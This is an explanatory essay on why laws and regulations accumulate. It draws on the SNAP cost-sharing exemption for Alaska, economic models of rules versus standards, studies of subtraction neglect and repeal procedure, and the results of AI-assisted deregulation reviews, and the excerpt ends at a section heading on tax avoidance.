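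Senate Republicans needed Alaska Senator Lisa Murkowski's vote. Alfaro reports in *GOP wants to cut waste. Critics say SNAP exemption could do opposite* that they first proposed an exemption for Alaska alone, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled it out under the rules for budget bills. So they wrote a test that Alaska would pass. *Section 10105* (2025) lets a state delay its payments if its error rate "multiplied by 1.5 is equal to or above 20 percent", which is about 13.3% or more. A rate that high in fiscal year 2025 excuses a state until 2029, and one in 2026 excuses it until 2030.

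Nine states and the District of Columbia would have qualified on 2024 figures, while six states and the District qualify on the 2025 figures that Brookings reports. The effort to win one senator's vote had produced a formula, two sets of dates and an exemption for several places that had not requested it.

The formula also created a new problem, because a state that pays out $1 billion in benefits would owe $150 million for 2028 if its error rate were 13%, but nothing if it were 14%. Hawaii missed an exemption because it had lowered its rate from 20.94%, and one of its senators objected (Cato Institute, 2026). Fixing this would take another provision, perhaps one for states whose rate has recently fallen.

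Another legislator, Representative Don Bacon, told NOTUS that if a few states got an exemption, all 50 should. His colleague Jim Baird said that once you start making exceptions, it is hard to know when to stop. An official who has made no exceptions can refuse everyone for the same reason, but after the first one the official has to explain why Alaska qualifies and Hawaii doesn't, and each explanation could become a new clause. An AI developer that grants an exception to one government customer can likewise expect the next to ask why it doesn't qualify.

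Requests for exemptions do not always succeed, though. The House passed the Senate's text unchanged, so these complaints produced no further exemptions.

### One rule for everyone

If exceptions lead to more exceptions, a government might do better to commit to a single rule. In *General and Specific Legal Rules*, Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004) use speed limits as an example. Truckers, doctors and civil servants could each argue that their work is valuable enough to deserve a higher limit. A government that sets separate limits has to listen to all of them, and they know more about their work than it does.

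In the model, many people each do one risky activity. An extra unit of care in an activity costs the person doing it *c* and produces benefits worth 1 in total, spread evenly over everybody. More care is worthwhile whenever *c* is less than 1. The rule-maker knows none of these numbers and naively believes the people who lobby.

With a separate rule for each activity, owners bear the whole cost of their care and get almost none of the benefit. They all lobby for less care, even those whose care is worthwhile, and nobody else has enough at stake to oppose them. The required level of care falls by about *c*. With one rule for all activities, owners who win a lower requirement for themselves also lower it for everyone whose care protects them, so they lobby for more care if their *c* is below 1 and for less if it is above 1. The requirement changes by 1 minus the average *c* of those who lobby.

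If *c* is 0.5 for everyone, each extra unit of care produces a net gain of 0.5. Separate rules reduce care by 0.5 and so lose 0.25 per activity, while the single rule raises care by 0.5 and gains 0.25. If half the activities have a *c* of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, equal lobbying on both sides leaves the single rule unchanged. Separate rules lose 0.25 on each activity with the lower *c* but gain 0.75 on each with the higher *c*, where less care is an improvement.

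| Average gain per activity | One rule | Separate rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care costs 0.5 everywhere | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Care costs 0.5 in half, 1.5 in half | 0 | +0.25 |

A single rule resists lobbying but works poorly when activities differ greatly. It also reduces spending on lobbying, because only people with unusually strong views lobby. In the model, separate rules are most useful where the general law is too strict, which is awkward for people who want special rules for an industry because the general law is too lax.

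The argument depends on a rule-maker who can commit to one rule in advance, which is difficult. The Senate's procedures stopped a law that named Alaska, but not a general formula that its drafters had chosen because Alaska would qualify. Mahoney and Sanchirico acknowledge that vague general rules have a different weakness. If the single rule is "take reasonable care", people can hire lawyers instead of lobbyists and get their exceptions through court decisions.

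### A test across 21 countries

The best comparative evidence comes from *Testing theories of policy growth*, in which Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach tested four explanations against each other. They read the environmental laws of 21 rich democracies from 1976 to 2020 and listed 48 targets, such as carbon dioxide from industrial plants, and a dozen types of instrument, such as bans, taxes and subsidies. They counted each pairing of a target with an instrument as one measure. The average country went from 40 measures in 1976 to 115 in 2020, when Japan had 46 and France had 230.

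For every country and week, the researchers recorded whether the government had added a measure, and estimated what made an addition more likely. Their indicator for organized interests was *corporatism*, an arrangement in which the government negotiates policy with a few large associations that represent employers, workers and other groups. In a pluralist system, many smaller groups compete for access and may cancel each other out. For public demand, the researchers used *salience*, the share of party manifestos devoted to the environment. They took the government's risk of losing office and its institutional fragmentation from existing indices. Fragmentation meant how many veto points there were and how far the people who controlled them disagreed.

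The results below show how the odds of an addition changed when a country moved roughly from the bottom quarter to the top quarter on each indicator. Hard instruments are obligations such as standards, bans and taxes. Soft ones include subsidies, public investment, information and voluntary schemes.

| Indicator | All measures | Hard | Soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporatism | +80% | +60% | +190% |
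| Public salience | +20% | +20% | +40% |
| Institutional fragmentation | Negligible | No clear effect | +70% |
| Electoral competition | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

An 80% increase in the odds would raise a country's chance of adding a measure in a given week from, for example, 2% to about 3.5%. The corporatism result also held after controlling for the number of environmental groups per person, so it doesn't just reflect a larger number of activists.

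Fragmentation was associated with more subsidies and voluntary schemes but not with more bans, as we would expect if Teles's toll-takers add measures that benefit them. Corporatism likewise had its largest effect on soft instruments like these. But it also raised the odds of new obligations by 60%, which is surprising if organized groups mainly want favors. Perhaps regular negotiation makes it easier to agree on anything, including rules that some negotiators dislike.

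EU membership raised the odds by 170%, a larger effect than any of the four explanations had for measures as a whole. High public debt was associated with far fewer additions.

The study covers only one policy field, and the researchers suggest that governments facing a close election might be more active in areas such as social policy, where voters feel the effects sooner. The indicators are also indirect. Corporatism measures how a country organizes its negotiations, not how much anyone lobbies, and a large association may behave differently from Olson's ten firms because its members bear much of the cost of what it asks for. Manifestos show only what parties think voters care about. They tracked media coverage of the environment reasonably well, except in Italy and Portugal, and excluding those two countries didn't change the main findings.

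A more basic limitation is that the study doesn't count the exceptions within policies. If a government exempts ten factories from an existing emission standard, the target and the instrument stay the same, so the count doesn't change. The study is still good evidence that organized access to government makes policies accumulate.

### When the exception is right

Someone who writes a general rule can't foresee every case it will cover. The people affected by its mistakes know about them first and have the strongest reason to complain, so a sensible correction and a favor to a lobby can both begin with a request from the people who would benefit. Exempting lifeguards from a ban on running at a swimming pool is a sensible correction, even if the lifeguards are the ones who ask for it.

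Teles accepts some of this. He told RealClearPolicy that there is no simple way to decide who qualifies for disability benefits, and that simplifying the process much would lead to bad decisions. *Kludgeocracy and Representation* (2013) agrees with most of his diagnosis but argues that these complicated compromises are mostly good for democracy, since a senator who gets something for Nebraska is representing the state.

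One way to judge an exception is to compare the reason given for it with those it covers. Nelson's office said that Medigap insurers should be exempt from the new tax because the health reform would not bring them the surge of customers that other insurers would get. That reason applied to every company selling Medigap policies, and so did the exemption. The SNAP exemption matches its stated reason less closely. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee defended it by saying that Alaska's size and decentralization made errors unusually hard to avoid, but on the 2024 figures the exemption would also have covered New Jersey and the District of Columbia.

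## Why adding a rule is easier than repealing one

Alaska's exemption from its share of SNAP costs can last only until 2030, because Congress wrote an end date into it. Most rules have no end date and stay in force until somebody repeals them. That person has to think of repealing the rule, find out what it does, complete the legal procedure and overcome anyone who benefits from it. The person also needs a reason to go to the trouble, and may have none if the rule's burden falls on other people.

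Researchers have studied additions much more carefully than repeals. Hinterleitner and colleagues acknowledge that most work on policy growth assumes governments rarely abolish policies.

### Not thinking of removal

When people try to improve something, they tend to add to it, as the psychologist Gabrielle Adams, the engineer Leidy Klotz and two colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021. In one task, participants had to make a grid pattern symmetrical. 73 added squares, 18 removed squares, and three kept the same number, according to Science News Explores' *Most people will add something*. The team also read 651 suggestions sent to an incoming university president. Only 11% proposed removing an existing regulation, practice or program, according to Scientific American's *Our Brain Typically Overlooks This Brilliant Problem-Solving Strategy*.

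People who don't remove something might have considered it and decided against it, or the idea might never have occurred to them. The University of Mississippi's *Overlooking Subtraction* quotes Andrew Hales, another of the researchers, on these two possibilities. A Lego task helped to separate them. Participants had to stabilize a roof that had one corner held up by a single block, and they earned $1, minus 10 cents for each block they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the single block and let the roof rest on the wide pillar underneath. Of the 98 people who were told only about the 10-cent charge, 40 did this, compared with 60 of the 99 who were also told that removing pieces was free.

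If people had already considered removal and rejected it, the reminder should have changed little. It may also have reassured some of them that the experimenters allowed removal, but reassurance can't explain why, in versions of the grid task, practice rounds made people more likely to remove squares and a distracting second task made them less likely to.

Later studies found a weaker and less consistent effect. Fillon and colleagues repeated part of the work in 2022 and collected 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing it, according to *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in FORRT's replication database. But Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, found no preference for adding among adults on neutral grid patterns. Their Lego results showed a preference only if they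 counted people who both added and removed blocks as adders. Swedish adults removed more than Americans, and children aged nine and ten added more than adults. The grid and Lego tasks each had only 55 adults, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

People also respond to how much work each option takes. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of participants solved a grid by adding when adding and removing took equal effort, but only 29% did when removing took less. Repealing a rule, by contrast, usually takes more work than adding one.

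The suggestions to the university president are the closest of these tests to real rulemaking, but they are the hardest to interpret because someone who wanted to abolish a program might have kept quiet to avoid offending the people who run it. Hal Arkes, who studies decision-making at Ohio State University, told Science News Explores that leaders avoid cuts because adding people and money makes friends and no enemies. A reminder to consider cuts would not remove that political incentive.

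Where inattention is the cause, it should be easy to correct. Suter, Nielsen and Berger (2025), in *Subtraction neglect in perceptions of climate action strategies*, found that a brief prompt about adding and subtracting led people in Britain to propose more climate actions that involved cutting something out. A government that orders its agencies to list rules they could drop gives them the same kind of prompt.

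### Forgetting what a rule is for

Before repealing a rule, an official must work out what would happen without it. The writer G. K. Chesterton made this point in 1929 using the example of a fence across a road. He argued that a reformer who sees no use for the fence should not remove it before finding out why someone put it there.

A new rule often follows a problem that everyone has just seen. If the rule works, people stop seeing the problem, so after 20 years the rule may look pointless. Its cost stays visible because firms can report what they spend on compliance.

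Suppose a rule costs firms $1 million a year. Officials think there is a 90% chance that it no longer does anything and a 10% chance that it prevents accidents costing $20 million a year. Its expected benefit is $2 million a year, so they are right to keep it, even though it is probably useless. A study that settled the question would be worth $900,000 a year on average, because there is a 90% chance that it would let the agency drop the rule and save firms $1 million a year. But the agency would pay for the study and the firms would get the savings, so the study may never happen.

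It is often reasonable to keep a rule because no one knows what it does. DeHart-Davis, who coined the term "green tape", warned that cutting rules without evidence of what they do removes useful ones too. If forgotten purposes are a major reason rules survive, rules that state their purpose in the text should be easier to repeal once that purpose has gone.

### The same procedure in both directions

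In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration rescinded the requirement in 1981. It reasoned that carmakers planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The insurer State Farm challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the department had acted arbitrarily because it had not even considered requiring airbags instead of detachable belts.

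In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that courts should review the repeal of an airbag and seat belt requirement as leniently as a decision not to make a rule. It did so because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, treats repealing a rule as rulemaking. An agency that wants to repeal a regulation must therefore generally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will survive in court, just as it did to adopt the regulation. The Transportation Department issued a new airbag and seat belt requirement in 1984.

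Requiring the same procedure to add or repeal a rule slows both kinds of change without in itself favoring additions. The changes that still get through are those with the most pressure behind them. If a rulemaking takes 3,000 hours of staff time, an agency will make the time after a train crash. But if an obsolete form takes firms 500 hours a year, scrapping it would take six years to save as many hours as the rulemaking took, so the form stays. A hundred such forms waste 50,000 hours a year. The agency can save a lot of work by repealing them all in one rulemaking, but it still needs a reason for dropping each one.

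An agency repealing a rule may also have to argue against its own earlier evidence. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency changing its policy must explain itself in more detail if its new findings contradict those behind the old policy, or if people have relied on that policy. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

The Trump administration has looked for a shorter way to repeal rules. A 2025 presidential memorandum cited recent Supreme Court opinions in support of repeals, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. One of the opinions behind this effort was *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. If an agency says the law forbids a rule, it can claim that it must repeal the rule and so skip the policy arguments. Just Security, an online law and policy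 journal, argues that agencies have made this claim about rules that the law permits but does not require, and that they must still weigh the policy concerns in those cases.

### People who come to depend on a rule

The political scientist Eugene Bardach wrote in 1976 that people often consider ending a policy, but "it is not often attempted and it rarely succeeds." Inattention, ignorance and procedure can explain why few people try, but we need to look at who resists to explain why most attempts fail.

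Paul Pierson gave the best-known answer in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), a study of the Reagan and Thatcher governments. A policy creates its own supporters. Before a government introduces a housing benefit, the people who will receive it may not know that they will. Ten years later they have leases that depend on it, and tenants' groups and landlords will defend it. Abolishing the benefit would impose a large, visible loss on these people in return for a small gain to each taxpayer.

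Businesses can also stop opposing a rule once they have paid to comply with it. Suppose a factory must install a filter that costs $2 million and then $50,000 a year to run. At an interest rate of 5%, the running costs are worth $1 million in today's money, so blocking the rule before it took effect would save the owner $3 million. Once the filter is in place, repeal would save the owner only $1 million. It would save a new competitor the full $3 million, which gives the owner a reason to defend a rule they once fought.

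Pierson's argument works best for benefits such as pensions, because recipients know what they would lose. It works badly for an obsolete reporting form that nobody likes. The evidence that repeal fails also consists mostly of cases in which somebody tried and lost. These cases probably overrepresent famous fights over large programs and leave out small repeals that passed easily.

### Building on top of what is there

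Reformers who can't remove a policy often add a new one on top of it, which political scientists call *layering*. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, quoted by Hinterleitner and colleagues, define it as attaching new rules to existing ones in a way that changes how the original rules shape behavior.

For example, Congress created a cheaper pension system for US federal employees in 1986, designed to fit with Social Security, the general public pension. It mainly covered people hired from 1984 onward, and most employees hired earlier could stay in the old system. This avoided a fight with people who had planned their retirement around the old rules, but it left the government administering two sets of pension rules for decades.

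Replacing a policy requires overcoming resistance to removing the old one as well as resistance to the new one. Adding to the existing policy requires only enough support for the new part, so an addition can pass where a replacement would fail. Additions also make later repeal harder, because new provisions often refer to old ones, and anyone who wants to delete an old section must check what else relies on it.

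### When someone else carries the burden

A ministry can require every local council to file a yearly report without having to write any of the reports. If 300 councils each spend 200 hours on theirs, the requirement takes 60,000 hours a year. Repealing it might take the ministry 500 hours, which the councils together would save in about three days. But the ministry would get no benefit from the repeal other than, perhaps, some gratitude.

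In *Balancing Trade-Offs between Policy Responsiveness and Effectiveness*, Knill, Steinbacher and Steinebach (2020) propose two ways to link the people who write policies with those who carry them out. The first, which they call the "cost brake", is to make the ministry pay for implementation, or at least supervise and organize it, so that its budget limits what it can demand. The second is to give local bodies a say in the drafting, so that the ministry hears about design flaws that only show up in practice and needs fewer new policies to correct old ones. They expect "rampant" accumulation where both links are weak, slower accumulation where one is strong, and sustainable growth where both are strong.

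This is a conceptual argument about producing new policies, and the paper does not test it. It seems to apply at least as well to keeping old ones, since a ministry that pays for a useless report every year has a continuing reason to drop the report.

There is better evidence that governments often leave the costs to others. *Do Governments Put Their Money Where Their Mouth Is?* (2025) matched new social policies in 15 European countries with changes in administrative budgets from 1990 to 2020. Governments provided more money when parties debated the issue prominently, and less when power was fragmented or electoral competition was intense. A government that expects to lose office can take credit for the policy now and leave the delays to its successor. The pattern did not carry over well to environmental policy, so it seems to hold mainly where policies affect citizens directly. The study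 also doesn't show that ministries that pay for implementation repeal more rules.

### What AI-assisted reviews have removed

AI tools could help most with attention and information. A language model can compare every regulation in a code with the statute that authorizes it, which few agencies have the staff to do.

The largest attempt at repeal began in the US federal government in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, planned to use an AI tool to analyze about 200,000 regulations and to eliminate half of them by January 2026, according to documents obtained by the Washington Post and cited in Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. Housing department staff checked the tool's recommendations. One of them said it had misread passages and wrongly classed them as going beyond the statute, The Daily Beast reported.

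Actual removals fell far short of the goal. The government's count, *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*, lists 646 deregulatory actions, of which only 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. These totals include repeals that had nothing to do with AI, so the tool's share is smaller still. One action can delete many rules, but the 218 would have had to delete about 460 each, on average, to reach 100,000. The fiscal year ended about four months before the deadline, but by March 2026 the administration had still erased only a handful of big-ticket rules, according to a Bloomberg Law review summarized in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026).

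Some of the repealed rules were no longer in force. The Department of Homeland Security claimed savings of $47.7 billion from 32 actions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* notes that two of them rescinded security standards for chemical plants and the website that companies used to comply with them, although the legal authority for the standards had expired in July 2023. Nobody was still complying with these rules, though rules like them are probably the easiest for software to find, since it only has to compare them with the statute.

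American states have had more success at cutting text, though it is unclear how much AI contributed. Ohio officials credited an AI search tool with helping them cut 2.2 million words from the state's administrative code. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review in July 2025, but state agencies had already cut about a quarter of their regulatory requirements without it. New York started an AI-assisted review only in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI-Assisted Regulatory Overhaul to Cut Red Tape* (2026).

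Even when AI flags rules for repeal, the agency must still give reasons for each repeal, and the rule's beneficiaries can still sue. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that relying on AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

The same tools also make new rules easier to draft. If they speed up drafting more than repeal, the number of rules will level off at a higher total.

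Older language models also tended to add when they edited. *More is More* (2024) found this in most of the models and tasks it covered, though GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to shorten summaries. In two studies by Uhler and colleagues, 71% of GPT-4's answers added something, compared with 57% of people's, and 96% of GPT-4o's did, compared with 54% of people's. GPT-4 lengthened summaries in 76% of its answers when told to "edit" them and in 96% when told to "improve" them. These models are long out of date, and GPT-4o broke the word-count limits in more than 90% of its summaries, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. The effect of the wording is still worth checking before anyone asks a model to improve a rulebook.

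An agency usually has to publish a proposal and answer comments, however quickly it drafts a regulation. A company can change its staff manual without doing either, so faster drafting will probably lengthen company manuals before it lengthens federal regulations.

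## When precise rules are worth their cost

A long manual can save its readers work. If it explains what to do when a customer has lost a receipt, a shop assistant can look up the answer instead of phoning a manager. Rule systems might therefore grow simply because more and more rules come to save more work than they take to write. The legal economist Louis Kaplow set out this reasoning in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

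A legislature can ban the release of "hazardous substances" without finding out which substances are hazardous. Every factory owner and every judge who hears a case then has to find out. If the legislature lists the substances instead, it pays for the research once and everyone else can read the list. A precise rule costs more to write and a vague standard costs more to apply, so the better choice depends largely on how often people will have to apply the law.

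### The break-even point

Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, n the number of times people use it, s the cost per use under the standard and r the cost per use under the rule. The rule is cheaper overall when

F < n × (s − r)

A use is any time someone has to work out what the law requires, such as a business owner making plans or a court judging what the owner did. Suppose it would cost an agency an extra $180,000 to study dry-cleaning solvents and write a rule for disposing of them. Working out how to dispose of a batch legally costs $60 under the standard and $15 under the rule, so each use saves $45 and the rule pays for itself after 4,000 uses. If 2,000 dry cleaners each dispose of two batches a year, that takes one year. For a solvent that ten laboratories each throw out once a year, it would take 400 years. An AI developer can do the same calculation for a model that applies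 a rule in millions of conversations.

Kaplow gives dry cleaning as an example in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), an encyclopedia entry. Small shops would struggle to work out the effects of their solvents, and even if they could, each would pay for the same research.

The number of court cases is a poor guide to n. Thousands of people may follow a rule every day without ending up in court. Courts hear many negligence cases, but some involve accidents so unusual that a rule written for one would never apply again.

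A saving in 30 years' time is worth less than one today, and the solvent may be out of use by then. At an interest rate of 5%, a rule that lasted forever would need about 200 uses a year to cover its $180,000 cost. If there is also a 10% chance each year that new technology makes the rule useless, it would need about 600 uses a year. Standards should therefore last longer in fields that change quickly.

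### What people do when the law is clearer

The calculation so far assumes that people behave the same way under a rule as under a standard, but Kaplow expects them to follow rules more closely because they can more easily learn what a rule requires before they act.

A hypothetical factory owner has waste that is equally likely to be harmless or to do $10,000 of damage, and the fine equals the damage. An expert can tell the owner which it is. The advice costs $1,000 under a rule and $2,000 under a standard, because under a standard the expert also has to predict what a court would think.

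Owners who would earn very little from releasing the waste give up the idea without paying for advice. Those who would earn a lot go ahead without advice and risk the fine. Only owners in between find advice worth buying. When advice costs $2,000, it is worth buying for owners who would earn between $4,000 and $6,000. At $1,000, the range widens to $2,000 to $8,000.

An owner who would earn $3,000 therefore doesn't release the waste under the standard, but under the rule takes advice and releases it if it is harmless. An owner who would earn $7,000 releases the waste regardless under the standard, but under the rule takes advice and holds back if it is harmful. For each owner, the change from the standard to the rule is worth $500 on average after paying for the advice.

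These gains add to the $45 the solvent rule saves with each use. If better decisions are worth another $15 per use on average, the rule breaks even after 3,000 uses instead of 4,000.

### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

A rule-maker who settles everything in advance will get some cases wrong. A speed limit of 60 is too broad on an empty, dry road, because it bans driving at 70 when that would be safe. It is too narrow in fog, because it allows people to drive at 60 when they should be doing 30.

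If errors like these cost $20 per use, the saving falls from $45 to $25 per use and the break-even point rises to 7,200 uses. If they cost $45 or more per use, the rule never breaks even, however many people use it, because the cost of the errors grows with the number of uses just as the savings do.

Standards could avoid such errors because they let judges consider everything about a case, but Kaplow argues that judges don't do so. In an ordinary dispute over a small accident, nobody commissions extensive expert studies, and the court looks at only a few facts. Even a perfect judgment improves behavior only if people could have predicted it. A fair comparison therefore weighs the errors in an actual rule against both the errors an actual court makes and the mistakes people make when they guess what the court will decide.

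People who want to cheat also benefit from a clear rule, which is one reason tax law includes broad anti-avoidance standards.

### Detail is a separate choice

Kaplow separates when a lawmaker settles a law's content from how many distinctions the law makes. Rules and standards can each be crude or subtle, though people often assume that rules are crude and standards subtle.

| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
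| --- | --- | --- |
| Content settled in advance (rule) | "Release no solvents." | A table of limits for 200 solvents, which vary with the size of the river |
| Content settled afterwards (standard) | "Release nothing harmful", where courts ask only whether the substance is dangerous | "Release nothing harmful", where courts weigh the substance, the amount, the river and the cost of alternatives |

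The two standards in the table have the same wording, so we can't distinguish them by counting words. If a legislature replaces the more detailed one with the table of limits, the law may get 20 pages longer and become easier to follow. Some of the growth in legal codes could come from legislators writing down distinctions that courts were already making.

More detailed rules are worth having when the harm varies a lot between cases and people can easily find out which kind of case they are in. Kaplow's example is complicated rules about which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous materials. Most drivers never carry such materials and can ignore the rules, while the companies whose routes matter carry them every day and will learn the rules.

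From this he argues that neither heavy spending on compliance nor widespread ignorance of the rules shows that they are too detailed. This is correct but incomplete, because companies will also spend heavily to comply with a useless rule if the fine is large enough. To judge a rule, we would have to know whether the spending changes what companies do.

Detailed rules are less worthwhile when courts or officials have to classify the cases. A driver can ignore rules that don't matter to her, but a court has to establish the details in every case it hears, even if they never influenced anyone's behavior.

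### How standards turn into rules

If a situation covered by a standard keeps coming up, it eventually comes up often enough to justify writing a precise rule for it. The number of rules grows as more situations reach that point.

Courts make some law more precise through precedent. After a few similar cases, a court announces a test that later courts will apply, which Kaplow treats as turning part of a standard into a rule. He asks why courts wait, since they have to work out the answer eventually and people go without guidance until then. Waiting can bring new information, but a single case adds only one example, and lawmakers would often learn more by commissioning a study.

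Kaplow was mostly describing what lawmakers should do. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner had gone further in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), suggesting that lawmakers, perhaps without realizing it, tend to choose the degree of precision that keeps total costs down. If so, there should be more law where there are more people to use it.

Mulligan and Shleifer, in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation* (2005), tested a version of this. In their model, disputes range from very common types to very rare ones, and each new regulation has a fixed cost F. Regulating a dispute is worth b and costs an additional c. A government regulates the most common type first, then the next, until the remaining types are too rare to cover the fixed cost. If the share of disputes of type t falls in proportion to 1/(t + 1)², a population of N leads to regulation of every type up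 to

T = √((b − c)N / F) − 1

With a net value of $45 per dispute, a fixed cost of $180,000 and one dispute per resident, a state of 400,000 people regulates up to T = 9, which covers 90% of all disputes. A state of 1.6 million regulates up to T = 19 and covers 95%. The larger state needs about twice as much law to cover another 5% of disputes, so its newest laws will look trivial even though each is worth its cost.

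Mulligan and Shleifer measured the statutes of 37 American states in kilobytes and found that a state with twice the population of another had about 24% more law. Among the larger states alone, the figure was about 38%, close to the 41% that the formula predicts. They suggest that small states fit less well because every state needs laws on murder, elections and traffic, and because small states can save money by copying laws from large ones.

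Illinois has twice the population of neighboring Indiana and 40% more law. Some of the extra law covers minor matters, such as the Peephole Installation Act, which ensures that people in apartments can see who is at the door. Illinois also covers the same subjects in more detail. Indiana bans animal fighting in about 2 kilobytes of text, while Illinois uses 11, with separate bans on breeding dogs for fights, transporting them, making the equipment and providing a place to fight.

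The relevant number is how many people a law affects, which is not always the total population. In 1910 Wyoming ranked 47th of 48 states by population but 29th by number of miners, who often got hurt at work. States with more miners tended to introduce compensation for injured workers earlier, though the correlation was weak. Large states also licensed occupations about five years before small ones. The small states hadn't caught up in population when they began licensing, so their lawmakers were probably copying the large states.

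Mulligan and Shleifer found that, after accounting for a state's current population, neither its age as a state nor its population in 1920 helped to predict how much law it had. This counts against the idea that law simply accumulates, because older states have had longer to pass statutes and should therefore have more of them. However, the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and newer states may have started by copying an existing code.

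The results are better evidence for fixed costs than for efficiency. Mulligan and Shleifer's working paper, *Population and Regulation* (2004), called the model one of "efficient regulation", but the published version defines b as a regulation's political value, which can differ from its value to society because some groups go unheard. A large state also has more industries big enough to pay for lobbyists. Olson's account of organized groups could therefore predict much the same pattern, and some of the extra text would be exemptions for those groups.

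Population also can't explain much of the growth over time. The US population rose by about 19% between 1998 and 2019, which by the formula should have produced about 9% more law, but the Code of Federal Regulations grew by 92%. Germany's population barely changed, yet its federal statutes grew by 54%. These figures don't refute Kaplow's argument, because a rule can be used more often even if population doesn't rise, as happened with rules on online fraud. But using his argument to explain the growth requires evidence that the activities the rules govern became more common, which population figures don't provide.

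### When it pays to wait

Frequent use doesn't help a rule-maker who doesn't know what the rule should require. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives the example of a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Each bank knows what compliance would cost it, but the regulator doesn't, and the requirement has to be the same for every bank.

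In dollars, their numerical example could have extra capital at one bank worth $5 million to the rest of the economy, at a cost of $1 million for some banks and $10 million for others. The regulator considers every share of low-cost banks from 0% to 100% equally likely, so it expects an average cost of $5.5 million, which is more than the benefit. If it has to write a rule now, it will not require any extra capital, so there will be no gain.

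Suppose the regulator instead announces a standard, such as "take due care". A bank with low costs takes them as a sign that other banks' costs are low too, so it expects a strict requirement and raises extra capital. A bank with high costs expects a lenient requirement and does nothing. If more than 55% of the banks raise the capital, the regulator requires it from all of them. Banks that guessed wrong pay $500,000 to adjust. Even after those payments, the standard produces an average gain of about $760,000 per bank.

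The gain falls to about $460,000 if the regulator starts out more confident that the share is near one half. If adjusting costs more than $1 million, the low-cost banks no longer risk acting first, so the regulator learns nothing from their behavior and a rule does at least as well. A rule can also be better where one bank dominates the market, because that bank may hold back on purpose, expecting that the regulator won't force an expensive change later.

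This is a better reason for delay than the one Kaplow found inadequate for precedent, because the banks' own behavior can reveal costs that the regulator cannot otherwise observe. But delay doesn't stop standards from hardening into rules. In the example, the regulator still sets a fixed threshold for everyone, but later and with better information.

### Rules built from examples

The order in which cases arrive can also affect the rules. In Ellison and Holden's *A Theory of Rule Development* (2013), a boss knows the right action in every situation but can't fully describe it to an employee. The boss can only point to situations that have already come up and decide how broadly to apply each example.

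Suppose a shop manager wants staff to approve refunds of up to $100 but can only say "treat requests like this one the same way". (A real manager would just name the limit, but judgments such as which customers to trust are harder to put into words.) If the first request is for $50, she can tell staff to approve any request within $50 of it, and that one rule covers exactly the right range.

At another shop with the same policy, the first request is for $90. The manager can safely say only "within $10 of this one", which covers $80 to $100. A later request for $30 gives him a second rule, which covers everything up to $60. His staff now have two rules but still have to ask about refunds between $60 and $80.

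Ellison and Holden find that how well rules work depends on the order in which cases arise and on how far the boss can refine earlier rules. They take this as one explanation for lasting differences in performance between similar organizations. It also suggests that experience doesn't always lead to efficient rules. The second manager was right to add each rule when he did, but if a $50 request arrives, he should replace his old rules if he can. If he can only add rules, he will end up with three when one would be enough.

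### Whether rule-makers do the sum

This reasoning explains why actual rulebooks grow only if rule-makers count everyone's costs and delete rules whose benefits no longer exceed their costs. But Kaplow acknowledges that regulators may care more about their own costs than about the costs to the people they regulate.

Selfish regulators will write the rules that save them work, which may not be the rules that save work for everyone else. This could produce too few rules. If an agency gets only $5 of the $45 saved each time the solvent rule is used, it won't write the rule until it expects 36,000 uses, although the public would benefit from 4,000 onward. But the same agency might introduce a form that saves its inspectors $10 per case and costs firms $100 to fill in.

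Deciding whether to delete a rule is harder, because the cost of writing it can't be recovered. If dry cleaning declined until the solvent rule was used only ten times a year, the rule would still save $450 a year. It may be worth keeping even though it would not be worth writing today. An old rule that hardly anyone uses therefore doesn't prove that its makers have stopped weighing costs against benefits.

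People who don't need the rule still have to read enough of it to find out that it doesn't apply to them. If 10,000 people a year spend one minute each doing this, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the cost is $5,000 a year and the rule should go. Kaplow's inequality treats the cost of using a rule as constant, but every added rule makes the rest of the book slower to search. Someone who writes one rule at a time can easily overlook this delay, because each rule adds so little to it. English social workers deal with similar situations over and over, which is where detailed rules should help most, yet they found their guidance too long to use.

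## Evasion and the rules written to stop it

Once a tax office has listed the kinds of pay it taxes, an employer can look for a kind that isn't on the list. When enough employers have found one, the tax office adds it, and the employers look for another.

Tax lawyers distinguish *evasion*, which is illegal, from *avoidance*, which keeps within the wording of the law. When an employer hides wages, it breaks an existing rule, so the tax office mainly needs better enforcement. But if the employer pays wages in a form that nobody thought to tax, the government usually has to change the rule to stop it. Avoidance therefore probably adds more text to the law than evasion does.

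### Bonuses in gold and wine

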